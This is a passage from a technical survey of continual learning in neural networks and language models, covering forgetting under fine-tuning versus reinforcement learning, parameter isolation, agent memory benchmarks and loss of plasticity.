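The weight penalties nearly match joint training in the task- and domain-incremental settings but fail in the class-incremental one. Learning without Forgetting does worse than no protection in the first two settings, probably because the old network was never trained on images shuffled in the new way, so its recorded outputs carry little information about the old task.

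In a 2022 comparison, van de Ven and colleagues found the same failure on Split MNIST. When the task was known, EWC and synaptic intelligence reached about 99% accuracy. In the class-incremental setting they reached only about 20%, the same as plain sequential training, which correctly classifies only the last two digits it was trained on. Methods that replayed stored or generated examples reached roughly 90%. Weight penalties also did little better than plain training on the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST, so their success with shuffled pixels in the domain-incremental setting does not extend to every sequence of tasks.

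The output layer explains much of the class-incremental failure. After learning 0 and 1, the network gives the other digits a probability near zero on every old image. The weights that lead only to the outputs for 2 and 3 therefore have Fisher information close to zero, so EWC leaves them free to change. Training on 2 and 3 can then raise these outputs for all images, including old ones, because the new data contains no 0s or 1s to counteract this. The network may still be able to tell 0 from 1, but it labels both as 2 or 3. Even perfect protection of the old task would not teach it to tell a 1 from a 2, since it has never trained on the two together.

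The ranking also depends on the data and on whether the learner can store examples. *Class-incremental learning* (2020) compared thirteen methods on photographs. Among those without stored examples, Learning without Forgetting did better than weight penalties. When the network could replay stored examples, adding Learning without Forgetting gave worse results than replay alone, and adding weight penalties did significantly better than adding Learning without Forgetting in several tests. Methods that corrected the bias towards recent classes did best. A weight penalty can therefore be a useful supplement to replay in this setting.

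### Language models that learn from their own outputs

The fine-tuning that caused the losses of mathematics and medical knowledge described earlier trains a model on answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers and a program checks them. GRPO, a common algorithm, collects several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Training data that the model produces with its current weights are called on-policy.

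In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared fine-tuning on fixed answers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by teaching a Qwen model with 3 billion weights mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new task and unrelated tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. With GRPO, scores on the unrelated tests hardly changed as the model improved on the new task. With fine-tuning, the model forgot substantially as it improved, most of all in mathematics. Larger models of 7 and 14 billion weights started with better general abilities but showed the same trade-off under fine-tuning. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can forgot less about opening and closing drawers with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning.

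The best predictor of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found, under both approaches, was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the same answer. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly with probability 0.5, correctly in one way with probability 0.4, and correctly in another way with probability 0.1. Reinforcement learning that only removes the wrong answers ends with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the correct ones. Both probabilities have doubled, so the divergence from the old model is log 2 = 0.69. Fine-tuning on a written solution of the rarer kind moves its probability from 0.1 towards 1, and the divergence towards log 10 = 2.30. Both models would always be right, but the second would have changed far more. Shenfeld and colleagues proved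 that, among all ways of always being right, keeping the model's own correct answers in their original proportions gives the smallest divergence.

They tested the prediction in a small network that first learned to classify pictures of digits and clothes, and then trained further only on deciding whether digits were even or odd. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even one, so the network could succeed in many ways. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Changes in the weights, scaled by their Fisher information as in EWC, explained 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

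When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the small network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that the answers matter more than the algorithm. However, they do not know why a large change in answers on one task disrupts others, and they tested only models of moderate size.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. The advantage remained mostly unchanged when they removed a penalty for moving away from the original model, so they attributed it to the on-policy data. They explain it using a model whose probability distribution has two humps, one for old knowledge and one near the new task. Training on fixed answers stretches the hump near the new task to cover them, which draws probability from the old hump.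 Training on the model's own samples mainly shifts the hump that is already close. In a simulation where both methods learned the new task equally well, training on fixed answers lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old hump, and training on the model's own samples lost almost nothing. With only a single hump, though, training on the model's own samples lost more, 0.70 against 0.64. They also showed that fully on-policy data may be unnecessary. Fine-tuning on correct answers collected once from the original model still caused a lot of forgetting, but collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

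Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses written demonstrations instead. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher is given the question with a demonstration of a good answer, and the student is given only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems without demonstrations and 100% with them. The teacher's answers diverged from the original model's by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

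The student learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn and kept its performance on each, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each task fell once training on the next began. After learning facts about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of direct questions and 98% of indirect ones fully correctly, compared with 80% of each after fine-tuning. The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, which learned too little from the demonstrations in its prompt. It also worked poorly for teaching a model a fundamentally different style, such as writing out its reasoning.

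Later results are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a version in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's answer. After training on a set of programming problems, it gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in sequence. After the mathematics stage, SDPO scored 56.4% on mathematics and GRPO 44.7%, up from 32.7% before training. By the end of the sequence, SDPO had fallen to 34.4% on mathematics and scored 9.9% on tool use, where the original model had scored 48.9%. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. A version of SDPO whose teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step fell to near zero after the third subject.

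GRPO and self-distillation both learned from the model's own outputs, so on-policy data alone cannot be sufficient to prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues point to the density of the training signal. GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, while self-distillation corrects every word and so reinforces quirks in the teacher's style many times in each answer. A teacher that follows the student then passes those quirks back to it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training (2026)* likewise models self-distillation as a student that tracks a moving teacher, with the demonstration as a fixed anchor. Copying the student's weights to the teacher only every ten steps repaired much of the damage within a single subject.

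The choice of teacher can matter more than who writes the answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on seven sets of other tasks. For the model with 8 billion weights, the changes in accuracy were:

| Training | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written solutions | +16.0 points | −2.8 points |
| Reinforcement learning | +14.1 points | +0.8 points |
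| Own answers, corrected by the fine-tuned model | +13.0 points | −4.1 points |
| Own answers, corrected by the reinforcement-learning model | +14.2 points | +0.8 points |

Both distilled students started from the original model and learned from their own answers, but each ended up much like its teacher. A more capable teacher does not necessarily produce a better student. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model got worse at both mathematics and the other tasks after learning from a newer, larger model that was better at both.

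Xu and colleagues also found that changes in a model's predictions outside mathematics tracked forgetting more consistently than changes on mathematics, the measure used in *RL's Razor*. They measured the changes outside mathematics on the same tests they used to measure forgetting, so a closer match is unsurprising. A developer with a large model also cannot run every such test, which made a predictor based only on the new task attractive.

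Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, varied the main design choices separately in 1,200 training runs on two models. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers made almost no difference to retention. When the new task contradicted the model's habits, as with arithmetic in base nine, models learned much better from answers written by the teacher. The researchers set the learning rate so that no run lost more than 5 points on general tests, which left little forgetting for any choice to prevent and may explain the apparent conflict with the emphasis on on-policy data. Ordinary fine-tuning still learned the most on most tasks, but most self-distillation runs retained more than fine-tuning did at the same level of learning.

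## Storing new learning in separate parts

Weight penalties and distillation store old and new tasks in the same weights, where they can interfere with each other. Parameter isolation methods instead give each new task its own weights and leave the old ones unchanged.

In the two-weight example, training on task A ends at (0.5, 0.5). Suppose a developer freezes both weights there and adds a third, w3, which multiplies the first input but is active only on task B. Training on B raises w3 from 0 to 0.5, which moves the prediction from 0.5 to 1. The model now solves both tasks, and its loss on A stayed at zero throughout. But this method requires identifying the current task. If w3 were always active, the prediction for A would be 1.5, and if it were never active, the prediction for B would be 0.5. The model also uses three weights, although two could solve both tasks at (1, 0).

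### New columns and reserved weights

Andrei Rusu and colleagues introduced progressive networks in 2016. The first task trains an ordinary network, called a column. For each later task, the developer freezes the existing columns and adds a new one with random starting weights. Layer i of column k computes

h(i, k) = f( W × h(i − 1, k) + U₁ × h(i − 1, 1) + … + U₍k₋₁₎ × h(i − 1, k − 1) )

Here h holds a layer's activations, f is the activation function, and W holds the column's own weights. Each U is a matrix of trainable connections from an older column, so the new column can use old features or learn to ignore them. Nothing flows back from the new column to the old ones, so their outputs don't change.

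The network grows quickly as tasks are added, because each pair of columns needs its own connections. Ten equally wide columns have 45 sets of them. If each set is as large as a column's own weights, the whole network is about 55 times the size of one column, whereas ten separate networks would be ten times the size. Rusu and colleagues reduced the number of weights by compressing the old columns' activations before passing them on, but the network still grows with every task. The connections let a new task start from old features. When Rusu and colleagues added a column for a new Atari game to columns trained on other games, the new column learned better than a fresh network in 8 of 12 games and worse in two.

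PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik published in 2018, keeps the network the same size and divides up its weights:

1. Train all the free weights on the new task.
2. In each layer, set a fixed share of them to zero, choosing the smallest.
3. Briefly retrain the remaining ones, then freeze them permanently.
4. Use the zeroed weights as the free weights for the next task.

A list records which task each weight belongs to. When the network performs an old task, it switches off every weight added for later tasks.

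In the two-weight example, PackNet would have to remove one of the two equal weights after learning A. If it removes w2 and retrains w1, the weights become (1, 0), which also solve B. If it removes w1, retraining raises w2 to 1, and training on B then raises the free weight w1 from 0 to 1. The model then uses (0, 1) for A and (1, 1) for B, so it again needs the task identity to choose between them.

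If each task keeps half of the free weights, about 3% of the network's weights remain free after five tasks and 0.1% after ten. A developer who knows that 20 tasks are coming can give each one 5%, but the number of tasks is rarely known in advance. Mallya and Lazebnik fitted three more image-classification tasks into a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and reached accuracies close to those of separate networks.

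Freezing a task's weights prevents them from improving. If the network learns a better feature for an earlier task while training on a later one, the earlier task cannot use it. The frozen weights also stay occupied after the task stops recurring, unless someone releases them.

### Retention and transfer in Continual World

Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World in 2021 to measure more than forgetting. A simulated robot arm learns ten skills, such as using a hammer and closing a window, for a million steps each, and then goes through the same ten again. The agents know which task they are on. These are some of the results for the sequence of 20:

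| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 5% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| EWC | 60% | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 80% | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all stored experience | 12% | 0.07 | −1.34 |

Forward transfer here follows the learning-curve formula from Pan and colleagues. Plain training benefited from earlier tasks but forgot them. EWC retained the old tasks but learned new ones more slowly. PackNet retained the old tasks and learned new ones about as fast as plain training.

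The replay agent has a low forgetting score because it learned little. It drew its training data evenly from everything it had stored, so by the end of the task sequence only about a twentieth of the data came from the current task. CLEAR avoided this by reserving half of each batch for new experience.

Wołczyk and colleagues also estimated how much transfer was available by finding, for each task, the earlier task that helped most when an agent trained on just those two. Transfer from these earlier tasks averaged 0.46, more than twice what PackNet achieved, so a method can prevent all forgetting and still miss much of the available transfer.

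### A fast learner beside a slow one

Progressive networks and PackNet need to be told which task they are performing. Old and new learning can also be separated without task labels, by having one part of a system learn quickly and another slowly. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain works this way, a theory now known as complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and keeps them apart from each other. It replays them to the neocortex, which slowly learns what many experiences have in common.

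French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, tested whether learning slowly is enough to protect old knowledge. A small network learned to reproduce twelve patterns and then had to learn two new ones designed to conflict with them. At every learning rate tried, down to 0.0001, the network afterwards recognized at most one of the original patterns, and relearning them took as long as learning them had the first time. As in the one-weight example, slow learning helps only if the network sees old data again before its weights have changed much.

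French paired two networks of the same design, one for early processing and one for final storage. The early-processing network learns each new item while also training on pseudo-rehearsal pairs, which consist of random inputs and the final-storage network's outputs for them. Once it has learned both, its weights replace those in the final-storage network, and it can start on the next item.

French tested this on the voting records of 20 members of the US Congress. The network learned the members one at a time and had to name each one's party from 16 votes. After the last member, an ordinary network still recognized about 40% of them. The paired networks recognized 65% when each new member came with five random pairs, and 85% with fifty. Their hidden representations also became more compact, although the training rule did not require this. The random pairs protect the old knowledge, and the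 second network supplies a stable source for them. Separating the networks does not protect it by itself, because the copying step overwrites final storage completely.

### Permanent and transient values

Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea of two speeds to an agent's value estimates, its predictions of future reward. They argue that the stability-plasticity dilemma arises even when the agent uses a table with an entry for every state, so small networks are not its only cause. Suppose a state is worth 10 in task A and 0 in task B. A slowly updated estimate settles near 5, which is wrong in both tasks, while a quickly updated one has to be relearned after each switch. A larger table would solve the problem only if the agent could tell which task it was in.

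Their agent adds two estimates together. For a table, with P for the permanent part and T for the transient part, the value of a state s is

V(s) = P(s) + T(s)

After each step, which brings a reward R and a new state s′, the transient part learns quickly:

T(s) ← T(s) + α × [R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

When the task ends, the permanent part moves a little towards the total, and the transient part returns to zero:

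P(s) ← P(s) + β × [V(s) − P(s)]

In the example, the permanent part P might be 5 when task A begins. The transient part learns the remaining 5, which brings the total to 10. With β = 0.1, the permanent part then moves to 5.5.

Anand and Precup proved that, with suitably shrinking steps and tasks drawn at random from a fixed set, the permanent part converges to the average value over the tasks. No other fixed starting estimate has a lower expected squared error on the next task. If A and B are equally likely, a permanent estimate of 5 always starts with a squared error of 25, while an estimate left over from the previous task starts with a squared error of either 0 or 100, which averages 50. However, the permanent part stores only the average of the two tasks, so the agent has to relearn the difference every time.

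When no signal marks a change of task, the agent updates the permanent part every k steps and multiplies the transient part by a factor λ between 0 and 1 instead of resetting it. In a small grid world, every value of k they tried had at least one λ that beat ordinary Q-learning. They also tested the method with neural networks in two harder settings, an endless grid where the rewards for collecting coloured items reversed from task to task and an environment that switched at random between three simple video games.

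In both settings, the method beat a standard agent, DQN, with the same total number of weights. It also beat a DQN with a large replay buffer, whose stored rewards became wrong when the rewards changed. Replay helped CLEAR because its tasks looked different from one another, so old experience did not contradict new experience. The method even beat an agent that had a separate output layer for each task and was told which task was active. That agent's lower layers were shared and kept changing, so the output layers for inactive tasks no longer matched the features they received. Anand and Precup caution that a fixed, pretrained network under the output layers might have changed that result.

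### Several speeds at once

Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, use more than two speeds and apply them to a different quantity. Successor features are predictions of what an agent will encounter, separate from how much reward it brings. If ψ lists the expected discounted amounts of each feature after an action, and w lists the reward for each feature, the value of the action is

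Q = ψ · w

Suppose the features are reaching a green box and reaching a yellow box, and ψ is (0.8, 0.1). With rewards of (1, −1), the action is worth 0.7. If the rewards swap, the same behaviour is worth −0.7, which the agent can calculate without learning new predictions.

The agent keeps a chain of copies of the weights that compute ψ. The first copy learns by gradient descent, and after every step each copy moves towards its neighbours:

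θ_k ← θ_k + η_k × [g_(k−1) × (θ_(k−1) − θ_k) + g_k × (θ_(k+1) − θ_k)]

The rule comes from a 2016 model of synapses by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, in which the copies of a weight behave like the liquid levels in a row of connected beakers. The first copy has no left-hand neighbour, and the last one leaks slowly towards zero. Later beakers are larger, which makes η smaller, and the tubes between them are narrower, which makes g smaller, so later copies change more slowly. If a weight is 1 in the first copy and 0 in all the others, and the second beaker is twice the size of the first, one step might lower the first copy to 0.9 and raise the second to 0.05. A brief change to the first copy drains into the later copies, while a change that lasts gradually fills them.

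Chua and colleagues tested this in environments that change gradually. In one, a floor became more or less slippery, and in another, simulated bodies learned to walk or run while their mass changed every ten episodes. Methods that protect old weights, including EWC, did better than methods that restore the ability to learn by reinitializing some weights. The chain did better than EWC, and applying it to successor features usually did best. Agents with six or nine copies learned better than agents with three or none. The other methods still did worse when their networks were larger than the chain.

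They conclude that stability was the main bottleneck under gradual change, but they measured adaptation only through reward and did not measure plasticity directly. In their main tests, a noisy wave controlled slipperiness and mass, so old conditions returned and remembering them was clearly useful. The advantage persisted with non-periodic drift and with a random process that tends to return to its average, but it shrank when the changes were small. When mass changes were a quarter of the maximum, applying the chain to ordinary action values worked best. The chain requires plain gradient descent, because optimizers such as Adam can make it unstable, and every additional copy adds computation.

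### Adapters and memory layers in language models

Low-rank adapters, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 as LoRA, are the most common way to give a language model new weights. The developer freezes a table of weights W and adds the product of two thin tables, so the layer computes

W × x + B × A × x

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so a developer can keep one adapter per task and load the right one, as with PackNet's lists.

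The protection disappears when a single adapter stays on for every input, because it changes the layer's output for old inputs as well as new ones. If the adapter trains on several tasks in turn, they also interfere with each other within it. This happened to the medical model in *Sparse Spectral LoRA*. Combining separate adapters into one model does not reliably solve the problem. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) notes that merging adapters remains difficult and cites evidence that low-rank updates can make forgetting worse.

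Jessy Lin and colleagues took a different approach in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model includes a memory layer, a large table of slots in which each piece of text looks up only a few. The method trains only the slots that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely. A slot's score is its share of the lookups for the new text multiplied by

log( (N + 1) / (n + 1) )

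where N is the number of sample batches of pretraining text and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose two slots each receive 2% of the lookups for a new fact. If one appears in 990 of 1,000 sample batches, its score is about 0.0002. If the other appears in nine, its score is 0.092, so the method trains the second slot and leaves the first alone.

Lin and colleagues taught models new facts and then tested them on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Here are the falls in score when the methods had learned the new facts equally well:

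| Method | Fall in score on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 89% |
| Low-rank adapter | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

Training an adapter changed far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but the model still forgot most of what it forgot under full fine-tuning. The number of weights that change therefore matters less than whether old inputs depend on them. Sparse memory fine-tuning needs no task labels, because the lookup selects the slots, but it needs a model with a memory layer and a sample of old text to count how often each slot is used. The experiments tested facts, which suit a table of slots. A skill such as a style of reasoning might depend on slots that all text uses.

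### Memory outside the weights

A language model can also learn without changing its weights, by using information in its context window, the text it reads before answering. This is called in-context learning. Many agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, therefore save notes or records of their work and retrieve some of them for later tasks. Saving one note does not alter another, so this seems to avoid the stability-plasticity dilemma.

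Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, show that the conflict moves to retrieval, because old and new notes compete for a limited place in the context. They ran agents with frozen models in two simulated environments, ALFWorld, a household described in text, and BabyAI, a grid of rooms. Each agent worked through 200 cases of task A and then 200 of task B. It saved either full records of its actions or short lessons drawn from them. The table gives success rates on task B:

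| Environment and type of memory | Memory of B only | Memory of A, then B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, full records | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld, lessons | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| BabyAI, full records | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 |
| BabyAI, lessons | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |

In ALFWorld, task A was to put an object somewhere and task B was to put a clean object somewhere. Full records from task A showed the agent how to fetch and place an object without cleaning it. With these records, success dropped by 26.1 points on the cases that the agent could not solve without memory, but rose by 4.6 points on the cases it could already solve.

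The differences in the last column make lessons look better than they were in ALFWorld, where both kinds of memory ended within a point of each other. Lessons gained more from task A partly because they had worked less well with B alone. The largest gain in the study, 15 points in BabyAI, also looks better than it was. It came from storing each lesson separately instead of bundling all the lessons from a case. Success rose from 32% to 47%, still below the 55% with bundled lessons and the 49% with no memory.

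When the agents learned B first and then A, success on B in BabyAI fell by 4 points with full records and rose by 3.5 with lessons. In ALFWorld, it fell by 5.5 points with full records and 3.5 with lessons. Each test set had 100 cases, so each change amounts to a few cases.

Separating the notes by task reduces the competition. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had agents repair code over twelve rounds in which the same families of tasks recurred. Retrieving notes only from the current family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further streams, this method beat a shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so sharing memory was slightly worse than never updating it. The method applies parameter isolation to notes, and it too requires the agent to know which family a task belongs to.

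### Benchmarks for agents that learn

A good score on a sequence of tasks may come from a strong model that learned nothing along the way. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run every agent twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start on each problem. The gain is

(score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

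An agent that scores 0.55 with experience and 0.40 without, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

The benchmark covers six areas, from coding to forecasting disease outbreaks. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and earns more for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to early mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

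They compared an agent that simply kept the whole history in its context with agents that manage their memory:

| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Mem0, which retrieves extracted memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
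| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepad and the playbook, but Mem0 matched it with the same model. The sequences were only tens of problems long. Keeping everything takes more computation as the history grows, and eventually it no longer fits in the context window.

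They also divided the gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the conditions change, when only older experience can help, and plasticity is the gain on later problems under the new conditions. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability but adapted less well, and whole-history agents were among the most plastic. GPT-5.4 with its whole history showed almost no stability, although it could still read every old observation. So an agent can keep information and still fail to use it, much like the fine-tuned models that gave wrong answers although they still had the right facts.

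Memory was more consistently useful in *SCLATE* (2026), which ran ten models through 346 rounds of tasks. With every model, each memory setup beat the same agent without memory. But adding a specialized memory system to an agent that already had built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons, and no system was best for all the models.

The choice of tasks affects such results. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) built streams in which later tasks could reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and compared them with ordinary streams, which did not guarantee this. Memory designs performed much alike on the ordinary streams, but the controlled streams showed more clearly which designs could learn. On the ordinary streams and on tasks outside the stream, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. Benchmarks of unrelated tasks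 can therefore hide differences between memory designs, while benchmarks of closely related tasks may overstate how much memory will help an agent whose work varies.

### Moving memories into the weights

Dorovatas and colleagues compare storing new learning as text notes with storing it in a model's weights. A store of notes takes in new items quickly, keeps them apart and lets a developer delete any one of them, but it grows without limit, takes longer to search as it grows and generalizes poorly. Weights take up a fixed amount of space and generalize well, but items stored in them interfere with each other, and deleting one may damage others. A frozen model with notes also cannot adapt to a fundamental change in its data.

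In the seminar report, Kanan and colleagues suggest combining the two. The model would adapt through its context, and a developer would occasionally distil what had accumulated there into the weights, which would also limit the computing resources needed for an ever longer context. Dorovatas and colleagues develop this into a design with three parts. A working memory holds what the current interaction needs. A long-term memory keeps facts and experiences for the agent to retrieve when relevant. The core model changes only rarely, when it trains on stored memories during quiet periods. Once the model has absorbed these memories, the agent can compress or delete the originals.

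The self-distillation method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues already moves information from the context into the weights on a small scale. Self-distillation has had mixed results over several subjects, which suggests that repeated transfers may be harder than single ones.

Dorovatas and colleagues expect rare updates to reduce forgetting because new learning has fewer chances to interfere with old. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. French's small network gives reason for doubt, since it lost its old patterns however slowly it learned new ones. A model updated once a month on only that month's memories could lose old abilities in the same way. Dorovatas and colleagues accept that the risk remains and recommend using replay and limiting weight changes during consolidation. An agent can replay examples from its long-term memory, but these only cover what it has met since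 deployment. The developer would have to supply examples of what the model learned in pretraining, or generate them from the model itself.

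## Loss of plasticity, the opposite failure

Neural networks that train for a long time on changing data can gradually lose their ability to learn, a decline known as loss of plasticity. They learn each new task more slowly, or less well in the same time, even when they don't need to remember the old ones. Psychologists reported the effect around 2000, but systematic studies in modern networks are recent.

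Meinert and colleagues describe loss of plasticity as the opposite failure to forgetting, because changes that built up during old learning make new learning harder. In the grid of accuracies described earlier, forgetting lowers the figures below the diagonal, while loss of plasticity lowers those on the diagonal.

A weight penalty such as EWC can also lower the diagonal, because it holds important weights near their old values. Removing the penalty lets them move again. In a network that has lost plasticity, the weights are already free to move, but gradient descent no longer finds good values for them in the time available. Researchers usually check for this by training a freshly initialized network on the same data. If the fresh network does better, earlier training has made the old network worse at learning that data.

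### Thousands of image tasks

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives the most extensive demonstration. In each task, a network learned to distinguish two classes of photograph, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. The pairs were drawn from 1,000 ImageNet classes, which give about half a million possible pairs. For each task, the network trained for 250 passes on 1,200 small images and then classified 200 new ones. Later tasks are no harder than early ones, so a network that keeps its ability to learn should do as well on the 2,000th as on the first.

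The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, accuracy had dropped at every learning rate tested, to about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The learning rate, network design and optimizer affected when the decline began, but accuracy fell severely across a wide range of choices.

The second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An 18-layer network began with five classes and received five more at each stage, while still training on all the earlier ones. Up to 40 classes, it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes, because earlier learning helped. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. The network had all the old data throughout, so replaying everything does not guarantee that a network stays plastic.

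Another experiment needed less computation, so it could be run with more variations. The network trained on 800 versions of a set of handwritten digits, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and went through the 60,000 images in each version once. Its accuracy rose over the first versions and then fell steadily. Accuracy fell more in smaller networks, but it fell even in the largest, which had 10,000 units per layer. Changing the shuffle only once every million examples did not prevent the decline.

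### Simulated robots

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk forwards by controlling its eight joints. Every 2 million steps they changed the friction between its feet and the floor, so the agent had to adapt its walk. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

Part of the problem was the optimizer, Adam, which sets the size of each step by dividing a running average of the slopes by the square root of a running average of their squares. In its standard form, the first average responds faster to changes than the second. Suppose the slope has long been 1 and jumps to 10. The first average rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and the second only to 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099, so the step becomes about 1.8 times as large. If both averages use the constant 0.99, the step shrinks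 to about 0.77 of its former size. PPO did much better with this setting, but its performance still declined over later changes in friction.

The ant also failed when the friction never changed. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Experimenters usually stop at 3 million steps, so they could miss the collapse. Although the environment was fixed, the agent's data kept changing because its policy did. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to forgetting and loss of plasticity together, since the agent forgot a good way of walking and then could not relearn one.

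In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues found that a reinforcement learning agent's early learning can harm its later learning, which they called the primacy bias. The bias is a particular problem for agents that make many updates per step of experience, since they train heavily on the little they have seen so far. Nikishin and colleagues improved many agents by occasionally resetting the network to its untrained state while keeping the replay buffer. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of Dohare and colleagues' paper, suggests that loss of plasticity could explain the bias.

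### Language models

Most of these networks were small by current standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting embeddings. The models learned English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of new text each time, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell and discarded the copy.

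Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse straight after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The largest first got more than 1.5% better, because the other languages helped. The losses were relatively small, and the researchers had to smooth their measurements to locate where they began. They fitted the starting point with

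T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

where T is the number of language stretches before the decline and P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 stretches, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Jacob Springer and colleagues had found in 2025 that models of that size responded less well to fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, which fits, although their data came from a fixed distribution.

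Models can also lose plasticity without abrupt changes of task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three models with up to 27 million weights on a mix of all eight languages, and all three lost plasticity, though the largest lost it more slowly. If the formula holds well beyond the sizes tested, a billion-weight model would begin to lose plasticity at about 1,800 tokens per weight. Developers train some small models on tens of thousands of tokens per weight, so those models could lose plasticity before pretraining ends. The study did not test any remedy.

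### What changes inside the network

Because the learning algorithm stays the same, something about the trained weights must make them a worse starting point than random ones. Researchers have proposed four main explanations.

One change is that units stop responding. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit's input is negative for every example, its output and the gradients for its incoming weights are always zero. Gradient descent then cannot revive the unit unless earlier layers change its input. In the shuffled-digit experiment, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks.

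Another cause of lost plasticity is that the weights grow. Large weights can make the loss surface curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. With curvatures of 100 and 1, the learning rate must stay below 0.02 to avoid diverging in the sharp direction, and each step then removes less than 2% of the error in the flatter direction.

A third is that the units become redundant. Researchers measure this by the effective rank of a layer's activations, roughly the number of independent patterns they contain. The calculation divides each pattern's strength by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and computes

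exp( −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) )

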